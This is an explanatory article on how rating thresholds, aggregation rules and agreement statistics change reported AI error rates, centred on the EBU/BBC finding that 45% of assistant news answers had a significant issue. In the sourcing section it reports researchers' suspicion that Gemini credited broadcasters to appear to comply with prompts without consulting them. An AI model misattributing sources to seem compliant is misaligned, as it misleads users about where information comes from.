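# How severity thresholds and rater disagreement shape reported AI error rates

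## How judgements become an error rate

An AI error rate is the percentage of a system's outputs that contain an error, such as a misstated fact in a chatbot's answer or a missed finding in a machine-written X-ray report. Developers use these rates to compare models, and hospitals, newsrooms and regulators use them to decide what a system may safely do. A computer can count the errors when a task has one checkable answer, such as a sum. But much of what language models produce, such as advice or summaries, has no such answer, so somebody has to read it and decide whether anything in it is wrong, and whether it is wrong enough to matter.

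Competent readers often disagree about what counts as an error. A published error rate therefore depends on both the system and the choices of the people who measured it: what they counted, how severe a flaw had to be to count, who judged the outputs, and how they handled disagreements between judges. Changing any of these can greatly raise or lower the rate, even if the outputs stay the same. An invented example shows the simple arithmetic behind this.

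### From an answer to a percentage

Suppose a tenants' charity wants to know how often a chatbot gets rental law wrong. It asks the chatbot 100 questions and hires three housing lawyers as raters to judge whether each answer contains an error. In many studies, the rater is another AI model.

The charity needs a unit of analysis, the thing it will judge and count. It could use whole answers, sentences or single factual claims. The choice affects the error rate because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each of the chatbot's answers makes ten claims, and each claim has a 2% chance of being false independently of the rest, then 2% of its claims are false but 18% of its answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) contain a false claim. The charity chooses the whole answer because that is what a tenant acts on.

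The definition of an error must also specify which kinds of flaw count. An invented statute surely does, but a true detail missing from the charity's reference answer is a harder case. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice can change the error rate in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions from three small language models, and had seven models judge them for "hallucination", the usual word for false or unsupported AI content. Under the stricter of two definitions, an answer fails if any claim in it goes beyond a short reference answer. Under the looser one, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is false. Of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% when instructed to use the stricter definition and 59% when instructed to use the looser one. The main human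 annotator, using the looser definition, flagged 51%. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same two sets of instructions, flagged 54% and 52%, so even a written definition does not determine how a given judge will apply it.

A definite mistake may still be too small to count as an error. An answer that misdates a statute by a year harms nobody, while one that gives the wrong notice period could lead to a tenant losing the flat. The severity threshold is the level of seriousness above which a flaw counts as an error. Our charity tells its lawyers to flag an answer only if a flaw in it could lead a tenant to act against their own interest. A threshold of "any inaccuracy" would have produced more flags, and "could lead to eviction" fewer. At any threshold, a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a flaw just above it from a disastrous one. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own labels.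 Some schemes avoid it by giving each flaw a severity weight, which is a number of penalty points, and adding up the points. The result is a score rather than a share of answers, and someone has to decide how many small mistakes equal one large one.

The three lawyers now read all 100 answers separately. Seventy answers receive no flags, 15 receive a flag from one lawyer, 9 from two, and 6 from all three. To turn these flags into a percentage, the charity needs an aggregation rule, which converts several raters' judgements into one label per answer.

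| Lawyers who flagged the answer | Answers | Errors under "any rater" | Errors under "majority" | Errors under "all raters" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Error rate** | | **30%** | **15%** | **6%** |

The chatbot's error rate is 30% if one lawyer's flag is enough to count an answer as an error, 15% if at least two lawyers must flag it, and 6% if all three must. A charity that could afford only one lawyer would have found 17% on average, because the three lawyers raised 51 flags in 300 judgements (15 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 6 × 3). But the counts in the table are compatible with one lawyer flagging 25 of the 100 answers, another 16 and the third 10, in which case the charity would have found a rate of 25%, 16% or 10%, depending on which lawyer it hired.

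None of these rules is right in general. "Any rater" makes sense where errors are hard to spot. For example, two lawyers who have forgotten that Parliament repealed a provision should not outvote one who remembers. "All raters" makes sense where people flag carelessly or apply private standards. Many studies take the majority, and others add adjudication, in which the raters discuss their disagreements or another expert settles them. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, point out that the more experienced rater may sway the less experienced one during discussion, so a consensus can amount to one person's opinion. However the label is produced, it often becomes the reference label, which later users treat as correct when they score a system or another rater.

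### Measuring how far raters agree

A wide gap between the rules indicates that raters disagree, and statisticians have several ways to measure that disagreement. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of units on which raters give the same label. With three lawyers, it is the average across the three possible pairs. All three pairs agree on the 76 answers where the lawyers were unanimous (70 passes and 6 flags), and one pair in three agrees on each of the other 24. Raw agreement is therefore (76 + 24 × ⅓) / 100, or 84%.

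That sounds reassuring, though much of it comes cheap. A University of York teaching text, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, has a neat illustration. One observer answers "yes" for 20 people out of 100 and "no" for the rest. A colleague answers "no" every time without looking. They agree on 80% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement tries to remove what the raters' labelling habits would produce by luck, and the standard form is kappa:

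κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that maximum the raters achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, as with the observer who always says "no", and negative for agreement below chance.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two raters. It computes Pₑ by adding the chance that both flag to the chance that both pass, assuming they judge independently at their usual rates. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more raters by pooling all the judgements. Our lawyers flagged 17% of the time and passed 83%, so two judgements drawn at random from the pool match with probability 0.17² + 0.83² = 0.718. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.43, which means the lawyers achieved about 43% of the possible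 agreement beyond chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the lawyers, that is 1 − 0.16/0.283, again about 0.43, because the two coefficients are nearly equal for complete yes-or-no data. Alpha has the advantage of working with missing judgements and with any kind of scale. On an ordered scale, it can treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

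That last feature matters for severity ratings. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) works through ratings by five observers who placed newspaper articles on a four-step scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation takes the order of the steps into account and 0.48 if it treats them as unrelated categories. The York text describes a family doctor and a health visitor who each rated the health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Cohen's kappa was 0.13 on the four grades. Merging "poor" with "fair" and "good" with "excellent" raised it to 0.31, and keeping all four grades but penalising disagreements by the square of the distance between them gave 0.35. A severity threshold also merges grades, so the agreement figure in a paper depends on where the threshold is set, as the error rate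 does.

For numerical ratings researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the rated items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

The rater term captures each rater's consistent strictness or leniency, and the residual captures everything else. This is only one version of the ICC. An ICC is close to meaningless unless it is reported with four decisions that, according to Geijer and colleagues, change its value: whether the same raters score everything, whether they stand for a wider population of raters, whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several, and whether a constant gap between raters counts as disagreement.

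Choosing whether to report reliability for a single rater or for the average of several can alone double the figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports on three psychiatrists who scored 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on five-point scales. The pooled ICC was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.52 for the mean of all three. Averaging k raters turns an ICC of r into kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), assuming that the raters' differences are noise around a shared standard. The psychiatrists had no shared standard for one of the qualities they scored, whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and did so in 96% of the cases where a colleague gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. Alpha for this quality was −0.20, because scores for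 the same response were further apart than two scores picked at random from the full set.

### Why kappa falls when errors are rare

Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on how often raters agree, and this matters more as AI systems improve. If two raters agree on exactly 90 of 100 answers from a system that is wrong about half the time, and on exactly 90 of 100 from a system that seldom errs, kappa will be lower for the second system.

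| | Both flag | Only first flags | Only second flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Errors rare | 1 | 5 | 5 | 89 | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers and agree on 90. If errors are common and each rater flags 50 answers, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If errors are rare and each rater flags 6, chance agreement rises to 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, and kappa falls to about 0.11.

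Raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa, as Feinstein and Cicchetti showed in "High agreement but low kappa" (1990). In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated extraction of legal reasoning, scores for one quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. If one rater gives every item the same label, kappa is zero even if the other rater agrees on almost every item. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media commentary about AI harms.

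Kappa can fall as prevalence (the true share of items that contain an error) falls, even if the raters are just as accurate as before. The York text derives kappa for two raters who each judge correctly with the same probability, whatever the item. If that probability is 90%, they agree on 82% of items at any prevalence, because they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. But kappa is 0.64 when half the items contain an error and 0.25 when one in twenty does. An evaluation team that keeps the same raters and tests an improved model should therefore expect its kappa to fall.

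Feinstein and Cicchetti described another oddity, that kappa can be higher when two raters differ more in how strict they are. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, reproduce it with pairs of raters who agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.13 for two raters who say "yes" to 60% and 70% of cases, but 0.26 for two who say "yes" to 60% and 30%. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of "yes", which lowers it when those rates diverge. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this rewards a systematic disagreement that ought to count as unreliability. Pooling the raters' rates, as Fleiss' kappa and alpha do, removes that advantage but does not fix the problem with rare errors.

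The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different chance term. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) describes two raters who agree on 118 of 125 people, or 94.4%, but have a pooled kappa of −0.03. Gwet attributes the low kappa to treating every judgement as a possible guess. In Gwet's view, raters guess only on cases they find hard, and when nearly all the labels fall in one category, they have probably guessed little. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the pooled share of flags. This is a one-half chance that a guess agrees, multiplied by 4π(1 − π) as a measure of how much the raters guessed. For the rare-error raters in the table, chance agreement drops from 0.887 to 0.113, and AC1 is 0.89. For the common-error raters, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For our three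 lawyers, kappa is 0.43 and AC1 is 0.78.

AC1 has become a common remedy, but it has a serious weakness. If two raters each flagged six answers in 100 at random, they would agree on 88.7% of answers on average. Their AC1 would be 0.87, barely below the real raters' score, while their kappa would be zero. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) attributes a defence of kappa's low values to Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who argue that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the population is very uniform. On that view, a low kappa reflects a real difficulty, because raters who are good enough for a mixed batch may not be good enough to tell apart items that are nearly all alike.

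The defence is quite convincing for anyone interested in error rates. The rare-error raters flagged 11 answers between them but agreed on only one of these, so the system's error rate is 11% under "any rater" and 1% under "both raters". The common-error raters also leave a gap of ten points, but the difference between 45% and 55% would hardly change anyone's opinion of a system. Raw agreement and AC1 are high in the rare-error case because the raters agree about the sound answers, whereas the error rate depends on the answers that at least one of them flagged.

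Reporting positive and negative agreement separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested, makes this clear. Positive agreement is the probability that a second rater flags an answer, given that a randomly chosen rater has flagged it; negative agreement is the same probability for passes. The common-error raters score 90% on both, while the rare-error raters score 17% on positive agreement and 95% on negative. For the lawyers the figures are 53% and 90%, so when one lawyer finds a serious flaw, a colleague finds it too only slightly more than half the time. Shankar and Bangdiwala would rather replace kappa with a different single coefficient, but they also recommend a chart that shows the pattern of disagreements. Some AI papers now report raw agreement alongside the corrected coefficients, including *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).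 A reader who has raw agreement, kappa and the share of items flagged can calculate most of the other agreement figures.

### Cut-offs for acceptable agreement

Papers usually attach a word to a kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.43. That word comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), in which Landis and Koch labelled kappas of 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and in the next sentence they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

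Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is good, and data below 0.67 should not support conclusions. The lawyers' 0.43 is therefore unusable by Krippendorff's thresholds, though respectable on the other scale. Hayes and Krippendorff let the research problem determine the minimum alpha. Their newspaper ratings, with an alpha of 0.76, have about a 95% chance of falling short if the minimum is 0.80, and about a 1% chance if it is 0.70. Setting the minimum this way is sensible, because raters can be consistent enough for a rough comparison of two very different systems but far too inconsistent to certify that a medical device errs in less than 1% of cases.

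Prevalence also affects which label a fixed cut-off gives. The raters who are right 90% of the time are rated "substantial" on a poor system and "fair" on a good one. Switching to AC1 does not fix the labels, since they were made for kappa, and Geijer and colleagues call it inappropriate to apply them to AC1. People still do it. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* labels one pair of raters' agreement on schizoid personality disorder "moderate" using kappa (0.565) and "substantial" using AC1 (0.757), for the same diagnoses.

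### What raters' mistakes do to the rate

Agreement is also no guarantee of accuracy, because raters can share a mistake. To see how mistakes affect an error rate, suppose that each answer really is faulty or sound under the stated definition. A rater's sensitivity (Se) is the share of real errors they flag, and their specificity (Sp) is the share of sound outputs they pass. If p is the true error rate, the rate they will report, q, is

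q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the real errors caught, and the second is the false alarms. Gwet uses the same expression in analysing kappa. If a rater has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 each, and 5 answers in 100 are faulty, the rater catches 4.5 of the 5 and wrongly flags 9.5 of the 95 sound ones. The reported rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flags are false alarms. If 45 answers in 100 are faulty, the same rater catches 40.5, wrongly flags 5.5, and reports 46%.

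When the true error rate is in the middle of the range, the rater's false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel. Near either end, one kind of mistake outnumbers the other and skews the reported rate. This rater would report a 10% error rate for a system that never errs. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls only from 18% to 14%. Anyone who knows the rater's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate, p, but those are often unknown. Where experts hold different standards, as the psychiatrists did, there is probably no single p to solve for.

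An aggregation rule acts on the same two quantities. Put three such raters to work and assume that their slips are independent. "Any rater" then catches 99.9% of real errors, but it passes only 73% of sound answers. "All raters" does the reverse. Majority voting lifts both figures to 97%. The effect on the reported rate depends on the truth:

| True error rate | One rater | Any of three | Majority | All three |
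|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 31% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 45% | 46% | 60% | 45% | 33% |

Requiring unanimity comes closest to the true error rate when errors are rare, although it does so by missing more than a quarter of them, and majority vote comes closest when errors are common. Treating raters as independent is optimistic, because raters who trained together may share blind spots, and then extra raters help less than the table suggests.

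### Several criteria at once

In many evaluations, raters judge each answer on several criteria. The charity might have its lawyers check accuracy, completeness, citations, clarity and tone, and count an answer as faulty if it fails any of the five. Suppose answers fail each criterion 10% of the time, independently. The chance of passing all five is then 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so about 41% of answers count as faulty.

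The 41% figure depends on how the failures overlap. If the same answers failed every criterion, the combined rate would be 10%, and if no answer failed more than one, it would be 50%. Real failures tend to cluster, which lowers the rate below 41%, but only the breakdown by criterion shows by how much. The breakdown also shows which kinds of failure make up the headline rate, since an answer with a brusque tone and an answer with an invented statute each add one to the count.

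False alarms accumulate in the same way. A lawyer who wrongly fails sound answers on 2% of checks will fail 9.6% of them on at least one of five independent criteria.

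## News answers from AI assistants: the BBC and EBU figure of 45%

One in five UK adults now uses AI tools to keep up with the news, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). A much-quoted estimate is that such tools go wrong 45% of the time. It comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. The 45% combines several criteria, so it is higher than the rate for any one of them, and more than half of the answers counted toward it had no serious problem with accuracy.

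### How the broadcasters arrived at 45%

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each put the same 30 "core" questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The Finnish broadcaster Yle did this in Finnish and Swedish, making 23 sets of up to 120 answers. A few answers were missing because an assistant refused, a question failed to go through or no journalist was free to read the result, which left 2,709. In all, 271 journalists rated these answers and another 353 to "custom" questions on local stories. The headline rates exclude the custom answers.

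The core questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers favoured stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, and they did not write trick questions or select for difficulty. They advised each team to begin its prompts by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting, for example "Use NPR sources where possible." Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

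The journalists rated each answer on its accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether it separated opinion from fact, and on whether it "editorialised" by adding opinionated wording that the broadcaster had not used. A separate question covered the accuracy of direct quotes. On each point they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could.

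The general rule was that a flaw was significant if it had a material impact on the aspect of the answer under review, so on the other criteria a flaw could be significant without harming the reader's understanding. An entirely true answer with a useless citation has a material flaw in its sourcing, even if it leaves the reader with no false beliefs. The companion guide, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), nonetheless describes all of the 45% as containing something that could materially mislead the user.

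The same ratings yield all the rates below, which are the published percentages or follow from the published counts.

| Criterion | Significant issue | Some or significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 81% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 56% |
| Factual accuracy, without the question on quotes | 17% | 48% |
| Context | 14% | 45% |
| Opinion kept apart from fact | 6% | 24% |

The EBU's figure for significant accuracy issues is 20%, which counts an answer if it fails on either general accuracy or quotes. The rest of the 45% headline figure, 25% of all answers, counted only because of poor sourcing, missing context or some other fault. Lowering the threshold to include minor slips nearly triples the rate of factual accuracy issues, from 17% to 48%.

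The results for individual questions show that an answer's rating may have little to do with its overall correctness. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", which is partly a matter of judgement, and in 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. "Is Türkiye in the EU?" has a one-word answer, yet 18% of the responses had a significant issue. One Perplexity response to that question changed the ending of a sentence it quoted from the European Parliament. Parliament had written that the membership criteria were not up for negotiation, but Perplexity quoted it as writing that they "remain unmet". A reader who only wanted to know whether Türkiye was a member would probably not care, but a journalist has good reason to treat an altered quotation as serious.

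### Gemini's missing links

Gemini accounts for a large part of the 45% figure. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
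| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |
| All except Gemini | 34% | 18% | 18% | 14% |

Without Gemini, the headline rate falls from 45% to about 34%, and the sourcing rate from 31% to 18%. The rate for factual accuracy rises slightly, because Gemini had the fewest significant factual problems of the four. It did worse on quotations, with significant issues in 20% of the answers that contained any, and once quotations are included all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. Someone choosing an assistant by its headline rate would rank Gemini last by a wide margin, but might rank it first on factual accuracy alone.

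Gemini's sourcing figure reflects two problems. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to specific content, which the researchers counted as a significant issue regardless of what else the answer contained. In 54% it credited a source wrongly or in a way that nobody could check, typically with a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" and either no link or a link to someone else's website. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

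The request at the start of each prompt may have encouraged the second habit. The EBU researchers suspect that Gemini named the broadcaster to appear to comply, without consulting it. Users who don't ask for a particular broadcaster might see this much less often. The request also seems to have caused some stranger failures. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" Musk had not.

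But the request also steered assistants towards professional reporting, which may have prevented other mistakes. Nobody asked the same questions without it, so its net effect on the 45% is unknown. The request did make the broadcasters' names more prominent. Of the 2,709 answers, 2,221 used or claimed to use the broadcaster's content, and only these could editorialise in its name.

Language probably matters as well. Answers in English were more likely to include links, and 47% of Gemini's answers in the BBC's own set had significant sourcing issues, compared with 72% across all the teams.

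### Who judged the answers

The journalists worked for the organisations whose content the assistants were using, and which had a stake in the outcome. The report's foreword asks for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and for regulators to consider the prominence of public broadcasters' content in AI assistants. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, which helps protect the ranking of the four from bias but does not prevent journalists from judging all of them harshly.

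The evaluators were also well qualified to find mistakes, and they applied journalistic standards. In answer to a custom question, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when the investigation had begun during the appeal. Most readers would hardly notice the difference, but the BBC evaluator called the statement "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint.

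To keep the ratings consistent, the central team gave journalists written and video briefings, definitions, and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues on each question. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that the journalist had evidence for every significant issue and had classified it correctly. Where ratings seemed inconsistent, they compared similar cases and sometimes went back to the journalist, and the central team did a further check.

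These checks mainly guarded against mistaken flags. The EBU report describes no matching review of answers that a journalist had passed or given only "some issues". Missed errors were therefore less likely to be found than mistaken flags, which would, if anything, make 45% too low by the broadcasters' own standards. Because the checkers worked for the same organisations as the journalists, the checks could not correct for a shared standard that outsiders would find too strict.

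The report also doesn't describe any answer receiving two independent ratings, and it gives no kappa, alpha or other agreement statistic. If each answer was rated only once, the journalists rated about 11 each on average. A second rating would have added a lot of work, since some participants said that checking a single response could take several hours. But without double ratings, nobody can tell how many answers a second journalist would have placed on the other side of the threshold.

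### From 26% to 67% between teams

The closest substitute is to compare the 23 sets of ratings, which all covered the same core questions. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the sets. The range was 8% to 40% for accuracy, 14% to 51% for sourcing, and 4% to 24% for context.

With about 118 answers in each set, the teams' rates would vary somewhat by chance. If every team had faced the same underlying rate of 45%, and answers were independent, nearly all the teams' rates would have fallen between about 36% and 54%. The actual spread is much wider, so something else must have differed between the teams.

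The EBU researchers give several possible reasons why the rates differed, including the assistants' command of each language, the amount of online material in it and the technical set-up of the broadcasters' websites. They say that differences in how teams interpreted the scale are also "likely to contribute", and warn that the study wasn't designed to compare countries or languages. Each team rated only the answers it had generated, so a high rate could come from bad answers or strict journalists, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

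Two teams that both worked in English reported different rates, which suggests that language is not the whole explanation. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that journalists at Deutsche Welle (DW), the German international broadcaster, found "notable flaws" in 53% of answers, apparently its rate of significant issues. The BBC's rate was 37%, although that figure includes custom questions. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two broadcasters' websites. If all four teams that rated answers in English had marked the same batch, the results would have shown how much of the gap was due to strictness.

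The lowest of the 23 rates is still 26%, and every team found significant issues with free assistants that people use for news, so none of this means that the study exaggerates. But the 45% figure is an average over rating teams as well as over answers, and a different selection of broadcasters could easily have produced a figure several points higher or lower for the same four assistants.

### The BBC's two rounds

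The BBC had already run a smaller study. In December 2024 it put 100 questions to the same four assistants, and BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reported that 51% of the answers had significant issues and about nine in ten had at least some issues. Using only BBC ratings, the rate of significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in the later study. This is a fairer comparison than 51% against the later study's overall 45%, which comes from 22 organisations rather than the BBC alone.

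With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a fall of 14 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but several things changed between the rounds. The BBC tested mostly paid versions the first time (ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro) and free ones the second, which was likely to make the later results worse. The choice of questions, however, made the second round easier. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant settling the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants are known to handle badly.

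The list of criteria also changed, with impartiality and the representation of BBC content included only in the first round. The EBU researchers compared only indicators that both rounds had measured in similar ways, yet their first-round figure is the same 51% that the BBC had published for the full list. Either the dropped criteria had added nothing to the first-round total, or the totals for the two rounds cover somewhat different things.

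The answers the BBC evaluated improved unevenly between the two rounds. Significant problems with telling opinion from fact fell from 12% of answers to 3%, and those with context fell from 22% to 13%. The number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 to one. Significant problems with accuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, which is weak evidence of improvement because a difference that small could be chance. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not improve.

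### How "significant issue" became "error"

The wording of the 45% figure began to change on the day of publication. The study counted answers with "at least one significant issue", but in the headline of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU wrote that assistants misrepresent news "45% of the time". The trade site Journalism.co.uk ran *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, which an AI assistant drafted and a human edited. The business analyst Josh Bersin went further in *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025), and the marketing publication MediaPost ran *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*.

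These phrases make different claims, and the study's data give a different rate for each.

| Wording | Closest measure in the data | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "At least one significant issue" | Significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| "Have issues" | Some or significant issue on any criterion | 81% |
| "Contain an error" | Any factual inaccuracy, however small | 48% |
| "Produce erroneous answers" | Factual inaccuracy that could materially mislead | 17% |
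| "Misrepresent news content" | Significant inaccuracy about the broadcaster's content, among answers that used it | 15% |

The claim that "nearly half contain an error" is roughly true, but only by coincidence, because the 48% is a different set of answers from the 45%. The press release's claim that the assistants misrepresent the news is less accurate. The 15% covers only the broadcasters' own content, and one could reasonably add answers that credited a broadcaster with opinions it had not expressed. Even so, it is hard to see how an answer with no link misrepresents the news.

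Some retellings made the assistants look better than the study did. Barbara Massing, the director general of DW, said 45% of responses had "issues", but the figure for issues of any size was 81%. An EBU interview by Borchardt (2025) about the BBC's first round similarly described "about every second piece" as having issues, when the BBC had found them in nine out of ten. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* printed the 45% and the 81% side by side, although "distort" in its headline has the same problem as "misrepresent".

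The wording had also shifted in the first round, and the BBC was partly responsible. The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* took its headline from the BBC's report, in which the BBC said the answers contained "significant inaccuracies". The 51% included answers with faults such as failing to distinguish fact from opinion, and the BBC had a narrower figure available: 19% of the answers that cited its content had introduced factual errors.

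Broadcasters have used the findings to argue for regulation. After the first round, the BBC called for an "effective regulatory regime", as Tobitt reported. In October 2025, the EBU and its members urged EU and national regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. Massing, citing the 45% figure, called for political regulation and a fair share of AI companies' returns for creators.

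At a side event of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU asked the Dialogue to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI governance frameworks. It also called for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports these demands and cites the study's figures of 45%, 31% and 20% in support of its account.

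The components of the 45% support different policies. A rule requiring clear links and honest attribution would address most of the sourcing problems (31%), while a duty of factual accuracy would address the accuracy problems (20%). Neither figure helps much in deciding whether public broadcasters deserve a special status. That depends on how reliable they are compared with other sources, which the study did not measure.

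The answers were also more than a year old by the time of the Geneva event. ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 before the study came out, yet Çıtak (2026) still described the results as "new research" in April 2026.

### The case for a strict standard

The broadcasters have a good argument for counting more than plain falsehoods, because a true statement can still leave the reader with a false belief. One ChatGPT answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but investigated only 29, and found an effect in 25. A reader would conclude that climate change had played a part in 11% of cases, when the proper figure was 86% of the cases investigated. A check for wrong numbers alone might well have missed this.

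The EBU toolkit recommends that assistants cite sources so that users can check answers no editor has reviewed. Few users will spend hours checking, as the journalists did, and the assistants give them little reason to, since they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions and seldom expressed uncertainty. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The survey also found that 42% would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors, so broadcasters can lose trust over errors they did not make.

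The researchers also point out that one false statement about health, security or a war can do great damage, even if such mistakes are rare. They concede that news organisations sometimes make the same kinds of error, but argue that news organisations have procedures for admitting and correcting them.

This is a good reason to record faults in sourcing and context, but a weaker reason to add them to factual errors in a single percentage. A missing link makes an answer harder to check, and how much harm that does depends on whether the answer was right. In May 2025, ChatGPT told a Swedish-speaking user that Francis, who had died a month earlier, was the current Pope. A correct answer naming Leo XIV would also have counted towards the 45% if it had lacked a source.

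The argument about newsrooms would be stronger with a comparison. If journalists had rated a sample of the broadcasters' own short explainers on the same scale, without knowing who wrote them, readers could judge whether the 45% figure was alarming. Human-written explainers would presumably do far better on sourcing and invented quotations. Their results on context are harder to guess, since 45% of the assistants' answers had at least some fault with context and journalists often disagree about what a short article should include.

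### Other ways to define a wrong answer

Other organisations that test news and civic answers use different standards. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading models the same questions every day. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff rated repeated responses to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They scored the responses for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, and also wrote benchmark answers to the questions.

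The EBU and Full Fact can therefore classify the same fault differently. Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems in the EBU study, whereas Full Fact has a separate criterion for it. The EBU had no criterion for consistency. Each broadcaster put each question to an assistant once, so an assistant that answers any given question correctly on half of the days could receive the same error rate as one that is always right about half of the topics and always wrong about the rest. Asking again the next day may correct an error from the first assistant but will not correct one from the second.

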